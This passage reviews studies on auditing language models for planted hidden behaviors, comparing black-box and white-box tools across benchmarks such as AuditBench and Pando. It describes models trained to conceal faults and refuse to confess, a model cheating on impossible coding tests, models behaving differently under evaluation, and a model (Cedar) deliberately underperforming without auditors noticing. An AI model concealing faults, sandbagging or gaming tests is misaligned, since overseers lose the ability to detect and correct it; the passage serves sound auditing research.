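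The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. The behaviors included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They also trained the models not to confess. The AI agent auditing each model could always chat with it, and in most audits the agent had one extra tool. The agent ended each audit with ten guesses, and succeeded if another AI model judged that any of them described the planted behavior. They ran 16 audits per model with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

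The auditing agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The three best tools, all black-box, raised that to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Each used a second AI model to write a large and varied set of inputs. With the most successful tool, the audited model continued plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. When the agent had to write such inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone, so the improvement seems to have come from the help with writing inputs.

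The white-box tools helped in one group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The average success rate for this group rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models with the stronger training, the white-box tools did worse than chat alone by 3 to 4 percentage points.

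Access to internals helped the agent audit a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, but some black-box tools helped more. With chat alone, the agent identified the behavior in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. With either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, but with one black-box tool the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

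Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the answers expected by the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Taylor's auditors had made a similar mistake when they set aside a correct warning about Cedar.

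Another tool, "honesty steering", alters a model's activations to push it toward honest answers. It reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads.

### Different faults, different tools

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, also found that the value of white-box tools depended on the planted behavior. They trained versions of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer medical questions with one of three biases:

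- diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis
- choosing aggressive treatment for young patients
- choosing low doses for Asian patients

An AI auditor examined 163 of these models. It saw examples of their answers, questioned them and read their written reasoning. In some audits it also had a white-box tool. Another AI model scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. All three white-box tools raised the auditor's scores for the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered them by 0.21 for the age bias.

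Without white-box tools, the auditor tended to do better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often. The correlation was 0.79, out of a maximum of 1. This suggests that a tool's added value depends partly on how much the auditor can already learn from what the model writes.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled what information the models revealed. They trained 720 versions of a small Gemma model, each with its own hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. The task is similar to auditing the wholesaler's credit model, where an auditor wants to know which facts about a customer lead to a held order.

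Some models explained their rule accurately, some gave no explanation, and some confidently cited facts that played no part in it. When the explanation was accurate, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanation was missing or misleading, gradient-based tools raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools did not reliably help.

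Zhong and colleagues think this is because gradients reflect which facts change the decision, while the other tools mainly reflect which facts are in the input. At the wholesaler, an auditor using one of the other tools might learn that the credit model had registered a customer's address, but not whether the address affected its decision.

### Planted faults and natural ones

These experiments can be scored because someone planted the fault. But the way researchers plant a fault can affect how easily a tool finds it.

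Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 versions of two small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, but the tools still did much better on some versions than on others. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41% of the time on average in models trained directly, but only 16% in models that had acquired it from another model's answers.

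The tools also generally worked best when they could compare the model with a copy from before the fault was planted. An accountant could ask the librarian for the approved version of a program and compare it with the one in use, but an AI auditor may have no clean version, because a natural fault can develop gradually during the original training.

Planting can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues checked 80 of the *Pando* models and found that the models' scores for ordinary conversation had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. After the researchers retrained these models by a gentler method, one white-box tool tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most ability. A tool's score may therefore partly reflect the side effects of planting, which made this tool look worse but may have made tools in other studies look better.

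In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behavior in ordinary models instead of planting it, and changed the prompts to find its causes. In one example, the model Gemma 3 explained a short piece of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range as 2 to 9, when the code produced 2 to 11. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the maximum. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

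The researchers then asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behavior. It made some predictions from the conversation alone and others with one of three activation-reading tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the researchers got the same result with models from OpenAI and Google.

They suggest that planted faults are easier to diagnose because they often involve a concept that is out of place. If the concept "submarine" is active while a model discusses gardening, an auditor has an obvious lead. The cause of a natural mistake, such as the word "max", is usually already in the prompt, so seeing that the concept is active adds little. The auditor needs to know that "max" caused the mistake, and the tools' output almost never showed that kind of causal link.

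The predictor in this study could not alter the model's activations, and doing so might have revealed more. The study also covered only behavior whose cause the researchers could identify by editing a prompt. An auditor who can query the model could run the same experiments and would not need a tool to predict the results.

### Models that recognize a test

Editing the prompt is less useful for finding out whether a model behaved well because it recognized a test. The model may recognize even a realistic test without mentioning it in its answer or written reasoning.

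Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work, including Anthropic's own, showing that leading models can behave differently during evaluations. Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for unspoken awareness of being evaluated, and described this work in the system cards (safety reports) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most of the examples in these reports come with cautions about how far to trust the tools, because nobody knows the right answer.

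Auditors therefore most need white-box tools on a question where they have little means of checking those tools. The planted-fault experiments do not settle how well the tools would work on that question. For instance, none of the 14 behaviors in *AuditBench* was a tendency to behave well only during tests. A tool's poor result on flattery or medical bias suggests that it would also do poorly at detecting test recognition, but it is not a direct measurement of that ability.

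### How far behavioral tests can go

The case for relying on behavioral tests is strongest for small models with a limited set of inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left another eight clean. In some models, the flaw made the predicted risk too low for a particular group, enough to turn a 50% risk into about 27%.

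OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of 24 models three times, with access only to the model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the same model, so it found the flaw in 23 of the 24 models. A program written by people who knew what kinds of flaw to expect found the flaw in all 24.

GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. It reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check automatically, 60% failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but very small, and 15% of all checked reports described something they could not find in the model. But anyone who can query the model can check such reports without looking at its internals.

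The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two models, but this barely improved its description of what they computed. Neither model had a flaw, so this comparison does not show whether weights would help an auditor find one.

These results and the success of black-box tools in *AuditBench* are good evidence that many audits should begin with extensive behavioral testing, but weaker evidence that audits can stop there. The stroke models had only 25 inputs, while a chatbot accepts almost any text. The planted flaws were large, and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra named the three kinds of problem to look for. A small prediction model also cannot recognize a test and change its behavior.

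Cedar is the clearest counterexample. It was deliberately trained to perform below its ability, and the auditors spent many hours reading transcripts and trying prompts without detecting this. They detected it only when they could train the model. But Cedar was one model in a contest with one team of auditors, and a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to do so might respond differently to training.

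The findings may also soon be out of date. The auditor in *AuditBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even at the time, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools. New tools have also appeared since. Karvonen and colleagues tested one that was not in *AuditBench*, which turns activations into written descriptions. It did not help with natural behavior either, but later versions might.

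For now, activation-reading tools seem most useful for suggesting what to test. For example, the features about AI governance led the agent to ask about regulation. An auditor can check such a lead by questioning the model. But following leads takes time, and the auditors who examined Oak had no time left for the training run that would probably have exposed it.
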